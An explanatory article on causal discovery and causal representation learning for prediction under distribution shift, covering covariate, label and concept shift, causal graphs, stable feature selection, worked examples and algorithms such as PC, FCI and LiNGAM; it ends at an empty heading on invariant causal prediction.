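# Causal discovery and causal representation learning for prediction under distribution shift

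## Distribution shift, environments and causal graphs

Distribution shift is a difference in distribution between a predictor's training data and the data it is later used on. Predictors often lose accuracy when this happens. A model that forecasts sepsis well in the hospital where it was developed may do badly in another hospital, or in the same one five years later. One proposed remedy is to predict an outcome from its causes rather than from variables that merely correlate with it. Causal mechanisms tend to stay the same when other things change, so such a predictor should lose less accuracy under a shift.

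*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows and camels. In the training photographs, most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand in desert. A neural network can then reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will fail on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The background is a spurious feature, which means that its relation to the outcome may change or reverse in other environments.

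But suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in the other stand on grass. The animal's shape is related to the label in the same way in both countries, while the background's relationship to the label differs slightly, which is a clue that the background is a less reliable predictor. Each country is an environment, meaning a source of data with its own distribution. A hospital, a year or a type of camera can also be an environment.

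Ordinary training discards the clue. For a predictor f, the risk in environment e is the average loss there,

R^e(f) = E^e[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is the features, Y the outcome, and ℓ a penalty for wrong predictions (say 1 for an error and 0 otherwise). Empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools the data from all environments and picks the f with the lowest average loss. In the pool, if the two countries contribute equally, 85% of cows stand on grass, and the grass looks like a perfectly good cue. Arjovsky and colleagues set a harder target, which is the lowest possible value of the worst risk over all the environments that might arise, including ones nobody has sampled. That target means nothing until someone says what may change between environments and what may not.

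### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is usually described in terms of probabilities. The joint distribution of features X and outcome Y can be factored as P(X)·P(Y | X) or as P(Y)·P(X | Y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes. The hospital examples of the first two types come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

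**Covariate shift** occurs when P(X) differs between environments but P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, developers may train a model on younger patients and a hospital may use it on older ones, while patients of the same age with the same test results have the same risk in both places. Differences in P(X) between real hospitals are large. In *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, researchers trained classifiers to predict which hospital a patient came from, using 20 clinical variables from a database of 73,718 patients. The mean AUROC was 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This shows that the patients' data differ between hospitals, but not whether P(Y | X) differs too.

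In **label shift**, P(Y) differs between environments but P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than at another but produce the same symptoms at both. Suppose that 60% of patients with the disease have some symptom and 5% of the others do. If 10% of a hospital's patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has it with probability 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or 57%. At a hospital where only 2% have the disease, that probability is 20%.

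Under **concept shift**, P(Y | X) differs between environments. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, describe a well-known case in which researchers trained a model on hospitalized pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. But the model was meant to be used to decide whom to admit, and the association is dangerously wrong for people who have not yet been admitted.

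The types overlap, and authors define them differently, so a shift's formula is a safer guide than its name. The label-shift example changes P(Y | X) from 57% to 20%, so it is also a concept shift under the definition used here, which covers any change in P(Y | X). Butler and colleagues reserve the term for cases where P(X) stays the same. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* defines covariate shift so that P(Y | X) can change too.

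A deeper problem is that the formulas describe what changed in the data but not why. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs are distributed differently there, so analysts apply the standard correction for covariate shift, reweighting the training data to match, but accuracy hardly improves. The hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the readings needed to be calibrated instead. To distinguish a change in measurement from a change in the patient population, analysts have to specify how the data were generated.

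### A small causal graph

A causal graph does this with arrows. An arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. If someone forced A to a different value and held everything else fixed, the probabilities of B's values would change. Butler and colleagues use lung cancer as an example, and a version with four variables is enough for most of what follows. Workplace exposure (H) influences both smoking (S) and lung cancer (C), since smoking is common in some hazardous trades. Smoking also influences cancer, and cancer causes weight loss (W). The task is to predict C.

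Each variable gets a structural equation, which computes it from the variables with arrows into it plus a noise term U for everything left out:

- H := f_H(U_H)
- S := f_S(H, U_S)
- C := f_C(S, H, U_C)
- W := f_W(C, U_W)

The sign := marks an assignment, which shows which variable determines which. The last line therefore cannot be rearranged to make cancer a function of weight loss, even though the algebra might work. In the standard model, the noise terms are independent of each other and the graph has no cycles.

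The causal parents of C are S and H, the variables whose arrows point directly into it. Weight loss is an anti-causal feature, because the outcome causes it. If the hospital never asks patients about their work, H is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both a feature and the outcome.

From the equations it follows that the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable,

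P(h, s, c, w) = P(h)·P(s | h)·P(c | s, h)·P(w | c),

and each factor describes one mechanism. Many other factorizations are correct as arithmetic. The causal one is special because its parts can plausibly change one at a time. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, explain the idea with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different altitudes, so P(altitude) differs, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same, and P(temperature | altitude) should be similar in both. Factor the same data the other way round, into P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature), and both parts change at the border. That mechanisms are separate in this sense is a hypothesis about the world. It is easy to believe for mountain air and harder for hospital paperwork.

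An intervention changes one or more of the equations from outside and leaves the others as they were. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) distinguishes perfect interventions, which remove the influence of a variable's parents, for example by fixing its value, from soft interventions, which alter a mechanism but may keep some of the parents' influence. A law that ended smoking altogether would be a perfect intervention on S and would delete the arrow from H to S, while a tobacco tax would be a soft intervention.

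Seeing and doing come apart here. Among people who are observed smokers, hazardous work is over-represented, so their cancer rate is

P(c | s) = Σ_h P(h | s)·P(c | s, h).

If someone instead made the whole population smoke, workplace exposure would keep its ordinary frequency, and the rate would be

P(c | do(s)) = Σ_h P(h)·P(c | s, h).

The notation do(s) means that s is set by intervention. The formulas differ only in whether they use P(h | s) or P(h), and that difference is the confounding. The gap is even wider for weight loss, because losing weight is evidence of cancer but putting a patient on a diet does not cause it.

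None of this matters for pure prediction in an unchanging population, where weight loss is a fine feature, but it does matter when environments differ because of interventions, whether deliberate or accidental.

### Which paths carry information

A graph also determines which variables can be statistically related, and which of these relations vanish after conditioning on another variable. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it takes a given value or, for a predictor, using it as an input. A path is any route along the arrows, regardless of their direction, and every path is built from three kinds of arrangement.

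In a chain such as S → C → W, the ends are related through the middle variable. Smokers lose weight more often because they get cancer more often. Conditioning on C blocks this path, so the graph implies that smoking gives no further information about weight loss among patients with cancer.

A fork, such as S ← H → C, has a common cause in the middle, so smoking and cancer would correlate even if smoking were harmless. Conditioning on H blocks this path as well.

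A collider, where two arrows meet as in A → B ← C, behaves the opposite way. The path between A and C is blocked until we condition on B. Butler and colleagues give the example of severe asthma and heart failure, which they assume are unrelated in the general population but which both lead to hospital admission. If a hospital admits only people with at least one of the two, every patient without asthma has heart failure, while patients with asthma have it only at the ordinary rate. In a model trained on the hospital's records, asthma will appear strongly protective against heart failure. The association is real in those records, but it comes entirely from the admission rule and will be weaker at a hospital with a looser rule.

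The general rule is called d-separation. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z, whatever functions appear in the structural equations. If a path is open, the two variables are usually dependent given Z, although the associations along two open paths can cancel exactly.

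### The environment as a node

A causal graph can represent environments with a node E that has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism differs between environments. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) uses such graphs, called selection diagrams, in which the mechanism at the end of the arrow may vary arbitrarily. Mooij and colleagues (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, use context variables, which may stand for an experiment, a laboratory, a time of day or a patient population. Butler and colleagues treat E as a label without probabilities, whereas Mooij and colleagues treat it as a random variable, so that a method built for a single dataset can run on the pooled data with the label as an extra column.

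The graph lets us judge stability from its paths. If the chosen features block every path between E and Y, P(Y | features) is the same in every environment the graph allows.

If one region screens far more people for lung cancer than another, doctors there find tumours earlier, before patients have lost much weight, so the lung cancer graph has an arrow from E to W. The only path from E to C is then E → W ← C, where W is a collider. This path stays blocked if a predictor uses smoking alone, but opens if it also uses weight loss. With the earlier numbers, if early detection cuts the share of cancer patients with weight loss from 60% to 20% and nothing else changes, the probability of cancer given weight loss falls from 57% to 31%. A model trained where screening is rare will therefore overstate this risk where screening is common.

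Sometimes a model needs a feature that E affects, as in the pneumonia case. There E is the admission policy, which affects who receives intensive care, and intensive care affects survival. If the model uses asthma as a feature but leaves out intensive care, the path from E through intensive care to death is open. Had the data included intensive care, conditioning on it would have blocked this path, and Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the resulting prediction would hold under any admission policy. But if doctors also send the sickest patients to intensive care and the data don't record severity, intensive care becomes a collider between E and severity, and conditioning on it opens a new path.

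Stable features don't have to be causes either. In another example from Butler and colleagues, the task is to predict severe dementia two years ahead. Unrecorded neurodegeneration causes the outcome, and it also affects a blood or spinal-fluid marker (p-tau217) and the prescription of the drug donepezil. Clinics differ in how early they prescribe, so the graph has an arrow from E to the prescription. Conditioning on the prescription opens the path from E through neurodegeneration to the outcome, but conditioning on the marker does not. The marker is therefore stable, even though neither feature causes the outcome. Causal parents do have a more general guarantee of stability, under conditions on what shifts and what is hidden.

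The graph also accounts for the types of shift. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) considers a hidden variable U whose distribution differs between environments. If U influences only the outcome, and the outcome causes the features (U → Y → X), the result is label shift. If U influences only the features, and they cause the outcome (U → X → Y), the result is covariate shift. If U influences both, then P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change at once. The relation between features and outcome given U stays the same, but this is little help when U has not been recorded. An example in the lung cancer graph is a region with more hazardous workplaces, where even smoking, a true cause of cancer, predicts it differently.

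### Three separate tasks

People use the word "causal" for work on at least three problems, and they are easy to run together.

*Choosing stable features when the graph is known.* As in the examples above, someone who knows the subject draws the graph, including the arrows from E, and then chooses the stable features by reasoning about paths. The hard part is getting the graph right.

Causal discovery means finding the causal graph among recorded variables, such as the named columns of a table. Ni gives a simple example of why data alone may not determine the graph. With linear equations and Gaussian noise, the chain X → Y → W, the fork X ← Y → W and the reversed chain X ← Y ← W can all produce exactly the same distribution, yet changing X alters W only in the first. A larger sample of the same kind does not help, so discovery algorithms need further assumptions or data from several environments.

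*Finding the variables in raw data.* A photograph consists of pixel values, with no variable for "cow" or "pasture". As Arjovsky and colleagues remark, causal relations hold between the things in front of the camera and presumably not between pixels. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out that most work on causality assumes the causal variables are given, and use the term causal representation learning (CRL) for discovering them from low-level observations. In the full version of the task, the variables, arrows and mechanisms are all unknown, and only the pixels are available.

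Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A doctor can leave out the donepezil column without discovering a graph, and an algorithm that orients arrows between blood tests may be unable to find a cow in a photograph. Prediction may also not require fully solving any of them. Arjovsky and colleagues say that one rarely wants the whole graph, and their method searches directly for a representation of the photograph whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment.

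## When causes predict an outcome stably, and when they do not

The case for predicting from causes rests on a theorem. Suppose the data include every causal parent of the outcome Y, and environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y. Then P(Y | parents) is the same in every environment, however strong the interventions are. If the interventions can be arbitrarily strong, the best predictor that uses only the parents has the lowest worst-case error of any predictor.

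The invariance follows from Y's structural equation, Y := f(parents, U). Once the parents' values are known, only the noise U can vary, and intervening on another variable changes neither f nor U. The graph also implies this invariance. If a path from the environment node E enters Y through a parent, conditioning on that parent blocks it. Any other path enters Y through one of its effects and contains a collider downstream of Y, which blocks the path because the predictor does not condition on it.

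*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves the worst-case claim for squared error. Roughly, the proof pairs each environment with a twin in which the parents and Y have the same joint distribution but all the other features are random noise independent of them. The parents-only predictor has the same error in both. No predictor can beat it in the twin, because the other features carry no information there, so every other predictor has a worst-case error at least as large. The argument works for any set of features whose relation to Y is invariant, but it requires that the twins be among the environments that could occur.

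### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with one cause and one effect of Y:

- X1 := noise with variance 10
- Y := X1 + noise with variance 10
- X2 := Y + noise with variance 1

Predicting Y from its cause alone means guessing Ŷ = X1, and the mean squared error is the variance of Y's own noise, 10. Least squares on both features gives

Ŷ = (1/11)·X1 + (10/11)·X2.

X2 gets ten times the weight because it measures Y ten times as precisely. The error of this full predictor is (10 + 100v)/121, where v is the variance of the noise in X2. When v = 1, the error is 0.91, so dropping X2 for stability makes the error in the training environment eleven times as large.

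The benefit they get in return depends on what happens to X2 elsewhere. In the table, both predictors stay as trained and only the equation for X2 changes.

| X2 in the new environment | Error using X1 alone | Error of the full predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 0.91 |
| Noise variance rises to 5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Noise variance rises to 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Noise variance rises to 50 | 10 | 41 |
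| Unrelated random numbers with the usual variance of 21 | 10 | 36 |
| Sign reverses (X2 := −Y + noise) | 10 | 70 |
| Stuck at 1,000,000 | 10 | about 800 billion |

The causal predictor outperforms the full predictor only if the noise in X2 grows more than twelvefold. But the full predictor fails badly if the sign reverses, and as X2 grows without limit, only the causal rule keeps a finite error. The argument for using causes therefore depends on large shifts. If a developer expects only that the blood test will be somewhat noisier at some hospitals, the theorem gives no reason to drop the test.

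Someone who knew that the noise variance in X2 would never exceed 12 could put weights of 0.55 on X1 and 0.45 on X2, for a worst-case error of 5.5, which is lower than the error from X1 alone. If that limit is wrong and the variance exceeds 34, these weights give a larger error than the causal predictor, which uses only X1. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. They show that a predictor tuned to a given set of interventions does at least as well in the worst case as the causal one if the real interventions belong to that set, and can do worse if they do not.

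Christiansen and colleagues show that the interventions don't have to be unboundedly strong, because one is enough if it cuts every link between the features and the part of Y that the causal function leaves unexplained. The row of unrelated random numbers is an example, which could arise if a laboratory machine broke but still printed plausible values. If that could happen, no predictor is guaranteed an error below 10.

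Koyama and Yamaguchi give an example with photographs in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (2020). A photographer can photograph any dog in front of a green screen, so that the background gives no information about the animal. If the possible test cases include such pictures, a classifier that uses only the animal's appearance is optimal in the worst case. But if every animal always appears in its natural habitat, the background always helps, and the classifier should use it too.

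Regression on the causes can also predict better on average, not only in the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues consider an effect Z = γY + noise, where each environment draws its own γ at random. If γ has mean zero, regression on the pooled data has an expected error at least as high as that of regression on the causes. If the mean is not zero, their guarantee holds only when γ varies enough between environments. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria found the same trade-off in their simulations in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, where ordinary pooled regression did best close to the training environments and rapidly got worse further away.

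### How the guarantee fails

The assumption that nothing intervenes on Y is easy to violate. If a new hospital diagnoses a disease by different criteria, the equation for Y changes, and its parents no longer predict it in the same way. A change in Y's noise alone also matters. If the noise variance doubles from 10 to 20 in the worked example, Ŷ = X1 is still the right rule for predicting from causes alone, but its mean squared error doubles too. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore put an upper limit on that variance.

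An unrecorded parent causes a different problem. Hazardous jobs, for example, change what smoking predicts. If the risk of lung cancer is 20% for smokers in such jobs and 10% for other smokers, smoking predicts a 15% risk in a population where half of smokers have such jobs and an 11% risk where a tenth do. Under such confounding, the causal function, which describes what happens when someone sets the features, differs from the best predictor in the training data. Christiansen and colleagues find that the causal function still has the lowest worst-case error if some possible intervention breaks the link between the features and the hidden variable. If every intervention leaves that link in place, the causal function generally doesn't have the lowest worst-case error, although it does in linear models when the shifts are unbounded in all directions.

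Interventions also don't cover every way data can differ. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) mentions selection bias as a shift that is poorly described as an intervention. If a clinic sees only people who have lost weight, cancer is more common among its patients than in the general population at every combination of smoking and exposure. Knowing all the parents of cancer doesn't correct for this, because the clinic has selected on weight loss, an effect of cancer.

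The theorem is about P(Y | parents), but a model trained on patients aged 20 to 60 has no data on that distribution at age 85. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, prove that a predictor that relies only on causal factors and is optimal in training is also optimal in a new environment if every value the causal factors take there also occurred in training. Predicting outside that range requires assuming a form for the function, such as a straight line. With finite data, predictions can be poor inside the range too. A simple function may fit well where training cases were common and badly where they were rare, and a new hospital may have mostly the rare ones.

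Finally, data from the training environments can show that a relation was invariant across them, but not that it will remain invariant in a new one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that anyone can prove anything useful about unseen environments without assuming that the invariance extends to them.

### Choosing features from a known graph

When the graph is known, including the arrows from the environment variable E, a predictor can use features other than the parents of Y. One can find every feature set S for which d-separation implies that Y is independent of E given S, then choose the set that predicts best in the training data. When the graph is unknown, algorithms such as invariant causal prediction look for sets with this independence property.

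Predicting from a stable set can be much more accurate than predicting from the parents alone. Suppose the worked example had another effect, X3 := Y + noise with variance 1, whose equation is the same in every environment. The set {X1, X3} would then be stable, with an error of 0.91, compared with 10 for X1 alone. Adding X2 would lower the training error to 0.48 but reopen the path between Y and E.

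Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, call the best such set the stable blanket. It contains Y's parents and is part of the Markov blanket, which consists of Y's parents, its direct effects and the other parents of those effects. Once the variables in the Markov blanket are known, no other variable helps predict Y. The stable blanket is found by removing the direct effects of Y on which environments intervene, along with everything downstream of them, and then taking the smallest set that keeps all the information about Y in the remaining variables. Pfister and colleagues prove that regression on this set has the lowest squared error among regressions that carry over to new environments. If E acts on a variable Z, and Z and Y both influence X3, then X3 is safe to use only if the predictor also includes Z. The definition assumes a graph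 without cycles or hidden variables, which is the starting point for *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026).

According to *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021), a predictor built on everything stable has the lowest worst-case error if the causal graph meets a certain condition, but otherwise a predictor built on a subset may do better.

Sometimes no useful stable set of features exists. In an example from *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, lung cancer causes chest pain, aspirin relieves it, and smoking, which is unrecorded, leads to both cancer and aspirin prescriptions. Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers. Conditioning on aspirin opens the path from E through smoking to cancer, and so does conditioning on pain, which is a descendant of aspirin use. Selecting features by d-separation, which Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria call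 graph pruning, therefore leaves no features, and the model must give every patient the same average risk.

Their alternative is graph surgery, which predicts from the distribution that would hold if someone had assigned aspirin from outside:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer)·P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Both factors on the right are the same in every hospital, and the formula leaves out the prescribing policy. It still accounts for aspirin's effect on chest pain. Suppose that 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, chest pain affects 60% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others. With aspirin, it affects 50% and 5%. A patient in pain then has a 25% risk of cancer without aspirin and a 53% risk with it, because aspirin would probably have relieved pain from another cause. The model loses only the information that people on aspirin are more likely to smoke.

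Surgery works on every graph where pruning does and on some where it doesn't, including some where the mechanism that generates the outcome varies. It can still fail when hidden variables make the interventional distribution impossible to compute from the training data, and it needs the correct graph. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria tested it on predicting hourly bike rentals, holding out one season at a time and using their own guess at the graph. Surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of the eight tests, and a lower error than pooled regression in four.

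These methods borrow from the theory of transportability, which concerns causal effects rather than predictions. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, ask when an effect measured by experiment in one population can be carried over to another in which only observation is possible. Suppose a drug cuts deaths by 10 percentage points in younger patients and 2 points in older ones. A trial with equal numbers of each finds a benefit of 6 points. If the new population differs only in age and is 80% older people, the benefit there is 0.2·10 + 0.8·2 = 3.6 points. In general, the calculation is

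P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z)·P\*(z),

where z is age and the star marks the new population. For more complicated graphs, Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives a test. The effect is transportable if the rules for manipulating do-expressions can rewrite it so that the differences between populations appear only in terms without a do, which observation can supply. A stable predictor is the special case that needs no adjustment at all.

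### Predicting a cause from its effects

In many prediction tasks, none of the features are causes of the label. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses handwritten digits as an example. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the image, so the label causes the pixels. A classifier restricted to the label's causal parents would have no inputs.

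Something else is stable here. If mechanisms change separately, as with the weather stations, the stable part is P(X | Y), while P(Y | X) moves with the frequency of Y. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues therefore recommend modelling P(X | Y) and getting the prediction from Bayes' rule:

P′(y | x) = P(x | y)·P′(y) / Σ_y′ P(x | y′)·P′(y′),

where the prime on P marks the new environment. The frequency P′(y) may be recoverable without labels. Recall the disease that gives 60% of patients a symptom found in 5% of others. If 6.1% of patients at a new hospital have the symptom, the prevalence p solves 0.6p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.061, so it is 2%. This works only if different prevalences always produce different symptom rates.

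The same asymmetry affects whether unlabelled data, which improve an estimate of P(X), help to predict Y from X. They should not help if X causes Y and the mechanisms are separate, because P(X) then contains no information about P(Y | X), but they may help if Y causes X. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues reanalysed results from three earlier studies and found them consistent with this, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* reports similar results for language tasks.

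### Three conditions that conflict

Methods for photographs and text usually can't pick features from a list. Instead, they learn a representation φ(X), a set of numbers computed from the raw input, and train it towards some form of invariance. The right form depends on the causal graph. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, study shifts in which a hidden variable creates an association between the outcome and a nuisance factor, such as the lighting in a photograph, and the strength of that association differs between environments. They prove that all such problems belong to three families of graphs, and for each family they derive the condition that a representation unaffected by the nuisance factor satisfies.

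| Graph | Example | Condition on φ(X) |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the outcome causes the features | Eye disease from retinal photographs taken in clinics with different lighting | Independent of E given Y |
| Confounded descendant: the features include causes and effects of the outcome | Disease from a large panel of medical tests | Y independent of E given φ(X) |
| Confounded outcome: the features influence the outcome, and a hidden variable affects both the outcome and the nuisance factor | Whether readers find a product review helpful, when upbeat people write and read more of some kinds | Independent of E |

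The symptom example shows why a method cannot impose all three conditions without losing useful features. At hospitals with prevalences of 10% and 2%, the symptom occurs in 10.5% and 6.1% of patients, so it is not independent of E. The probability of disease given the symptom is 57% and 20%, so Y is not independent of E given the symptom either. Only the anti-causal condition holds, and a method that enforced either of the others would discard a useful symptom. Enforcing the anti-causal condition can likewise discard a cause. If the variance of X1 in the worked example rises from 10 to 40 in another environment, P(Y | X1) stays the same, but the average X1 among cases with a given Y changes from 0.5·Y to 0.8·Y. A method that enforced the anti-causal condition would then discard X1, the only feature guaranteed to predict Y stably.

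Wang and Veitch warn that the wrong condition may even increase a model's dependence on the nuisance factor. Even the right condition doesn't always make predictions robust. For confounded-descendant problems, the best predictor built on the representation is best in every environment. For anti-causal problems, that predictor's error can grow only in proportion to the change in the outcome's frequency. For confounded-outcome problems, there is no guarantee without further assumptions, because the hidden variable still affects the outcome directly.

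A developer needs to know roughly how the data arose before choosing a method. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to remove this requirement by using the data to make the choice. Their method measures how badly a representation violates each condition and gives most weight to the one the representation can satisfy while still predicting well. Their proof that this finds the right graph requires training environments that differ in P(X), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X), so that each condition can fail.

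### Does robustness require a causal model?

The results so far show that causal knowledge is sufficient for some kinds of robustness. Richens and Everitt prove a converse for an agent that sees some variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff. A classifier is one such agent, and its decision is the label it assigns. The agent's regret is the best possible expected payoff minus its own expected payoff. If the agent has zero regret under a large enough set of shifts, its decisions determine the causal graph and the associated probabilities for all the variables that influence the payoff.

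A small example illustrates the proof's idea. An agent has to guess whether Y is 0 or 1. It observes no variables, but it knows that someone will force Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise set X to 1 and leave Y alone. The chance that Y = 1 is then (1 − q)·P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), and an optimal agent changes its guess from 1 to 0 when this falls below a half. If the change comes at q = 0.375, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must be 0.5/0.625, or 80%. Repeating this with X set to 0 shows whether X affects Y, and enough tests of this kind recover the whole model.

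The conditions are demanding:

- The agent must do well under all mixtures of local interventions, which are changes that remap a variable's value without looking at the other variables, and it must do so for every variable that matters, including ones it can't see.
- Its decision must not influence the variables that determine the payoff. This allows prediction but excludes most control problems, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.
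- Some shifts must change which decision is best.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments, because finely tuned exceptions exist in which a variable affects the outcome but never the best decision.

If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak arrows may be missing. The theorem implies that someone could work out a causal graph from the agent's decisions, not that the agent stores one.

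Richens and Everitt conclude that an algorithm that adapts to both covariate shift and label shift must in effect determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X, and data on P(X, Y) alone are generally not enough to determine this. Their example of an agent that does adapt is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases affect the symptoms.

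This standard is much stricter than minimizing worst-case error. The predictor that uses only X1 has an error of 10 in an environment where an error of 0.91 is possible, so its regret is large and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Using that predictor doesn't require knowing whether X2 is a cause or an effect of Y.

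## Algorithms that search data for causal structure

When the causal graph is uncertain, a causal discovery algorithm may recover part of it from data. Checking every graph quickly becomes impractical as variables are added, because three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles and ten allow about 4 × 10^18. So most algorithms look for patterns that rule out many graphs at once. For prediction under shift, the important question is whether the remaining graphs all show the same causes of the outcome.

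### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm takes its name from its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, and works by testing for conditional independence. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, describe its steps:

1. Connect every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Remove the edge between any two variables that are independent.
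3. Remove the edge between A and B if they are independent given one of their neighbours, then given two neighbours, and so on. Note which variables separated them.
4. Wherever A – B – C remains and A and C are not connected, make B a collider (A → B ← C), unless B was among the variables that separated A from C.
5. Orient any other edge whose opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

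Suppose the data come from the chain smoking (S) → cancer (C) → weight loss (W). All three pairs are correlated, so step 2 removes no edges. Smoking and weight loss are independent given cancer, so step 3 removes the edge between them. Because conditioning on cancer made them independent, cancer is not a collider, and the algorithm returns S – C – W with both edges undirected. Three graphs fit this output: S → C → W, S ← C ← W and S ← C → W. They are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independencies, so independence tests cannot distinguish them.

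PC does better with a collider. In data on the whole population, asthma and heart failure are independent, so PC removes the edge between them in step 2. Hospital admission depends on both, but PC did not condition on it to remove that edge, so step 4 gives asthma → admission ← heart failure. No other graph is equivalent to this one.

For the lung cancer graph with workplace exposure (H), PC finds the four correct edges but orients none of them, even with unlimited data, so eight graphs remain possible. In two of them the causes of cancer are exposure and smoking, and in another two its only cause is weight loss. Someone who wanted to predict cancer from its causes would learn very little from this result. But if they know that smoking and exposure come before cancer, they can orient those two edges toward cancer, and step 5 then gives C → W.

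PC assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that every independence in the data follows from the graph, an assumption called faithfulness. Under these assumptions and with enough data, it returns the correct equivalence class, drawn as one graph in which some edges have no direction. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) warns that people easily read more into such a graph than it supports. PC can handle tens of thousands of variables if the graph has few edges and the tests are simple. With limited data, though, its output depends on the order in which the variables are listed (*A review of some recent advances in causal inference*, 2015).

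### Hidden confounders, scores and noise

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) allows hidden confounders. Suppose smoking were harmless, but an unrecorded gene made people more likely to smoke and to get lung cancer. Tobacco prices affect smoking, and radon affects cancer. In the data, smoking correlates with cancer, but prices do not correlate with cancer and radon does not correlate with smoking. If smoking caused cancer, prices would correlate with cancer, and if cancer caused smoking, radon would correlate with smoking. FCI therefore draws smoking ↔ cancer, which means that the two share at least one hidden common cause.

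FCI can sometimes rule out a confounder too. If two independent causes of Z are both unrelated to W once Z is known, then Z and W have no hidden common cause. Where the data do not settle whether an edge has an arrowhead at one end, FCI marks that end with a circle. Its output, a partial ancestral graph, represents all the causal models that fit the data, including ones with hidden confounders and selection of cases. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) describes FCI as infeasible for large graphs and presents a faster version.

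Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) scores each candidate graph, typically by its fit to the data minus a penalty for extra edges. It starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the edge that raises the score most. When no addition raises the score, it removes edges in the same way. With unlimited data it reaches the same equivalence class as PC, so it cannot orient S – C – W either.

Orienting that chain requires information other than conditional independence. LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, uses the distribution of the noise. Suppose a coin toss sets X to +1 or −1, and Y := X + N, where N is a second such toss. If we regress Y on X, the residual is N, which is independent of X. If we regress X on Y, the best line is X̂ = Y/2, which is right when Y is 2 or −2 and off by 1 when Y is 0. The size of this error depends on Y, so the error is not independent noise and we can reject the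 direction Y → X.

With Gaussian variables, the residuals are independent of the predictor in both directions, so LiNGAM requires that at most one noise term is Gaussian. Glymour and colleagues argue that exactly Gaussian variables should be rare in linear systems, because a sum of independent terms is Gaussian only if every term is. But the closer the data are to Gaussian, the harder it is to tell the causal direction. Preprocessing can also remove the non-Gaussianity that LiNGAM relies on, and a standard filter for brain scans removes some or all of it.

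Additive-noise models extend the idea to Y := f(X) + noise, where f is nonlinear. Except in special cases, the noise is independent of the input only in the true causal direction. If Y can instead be any function of X and the noise, a model with independent noise fits in both directions. The inferred direction therefore depends on the assumed form of the equation and may be wrong if that form is badly wrong.

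| Method | Main assumptions | Hidden confounders | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Faithfulness | Not allowed | An equivalence class |
| FCI | Faithfulness | Allowed | A class of models, some with hidden confounders |
| GES | A condition weaker than faithfulness; usually linear-Gaussian or categorical data | Not allowed | An equivalence class |
| LiNGAM | Linear equations, at most one Gaussian noise term | Not allowed in the basic version | One graph |
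| Additive-noise models | A curved function plus independent noise | Not allowed | One graph |

### Invariant causal prediction

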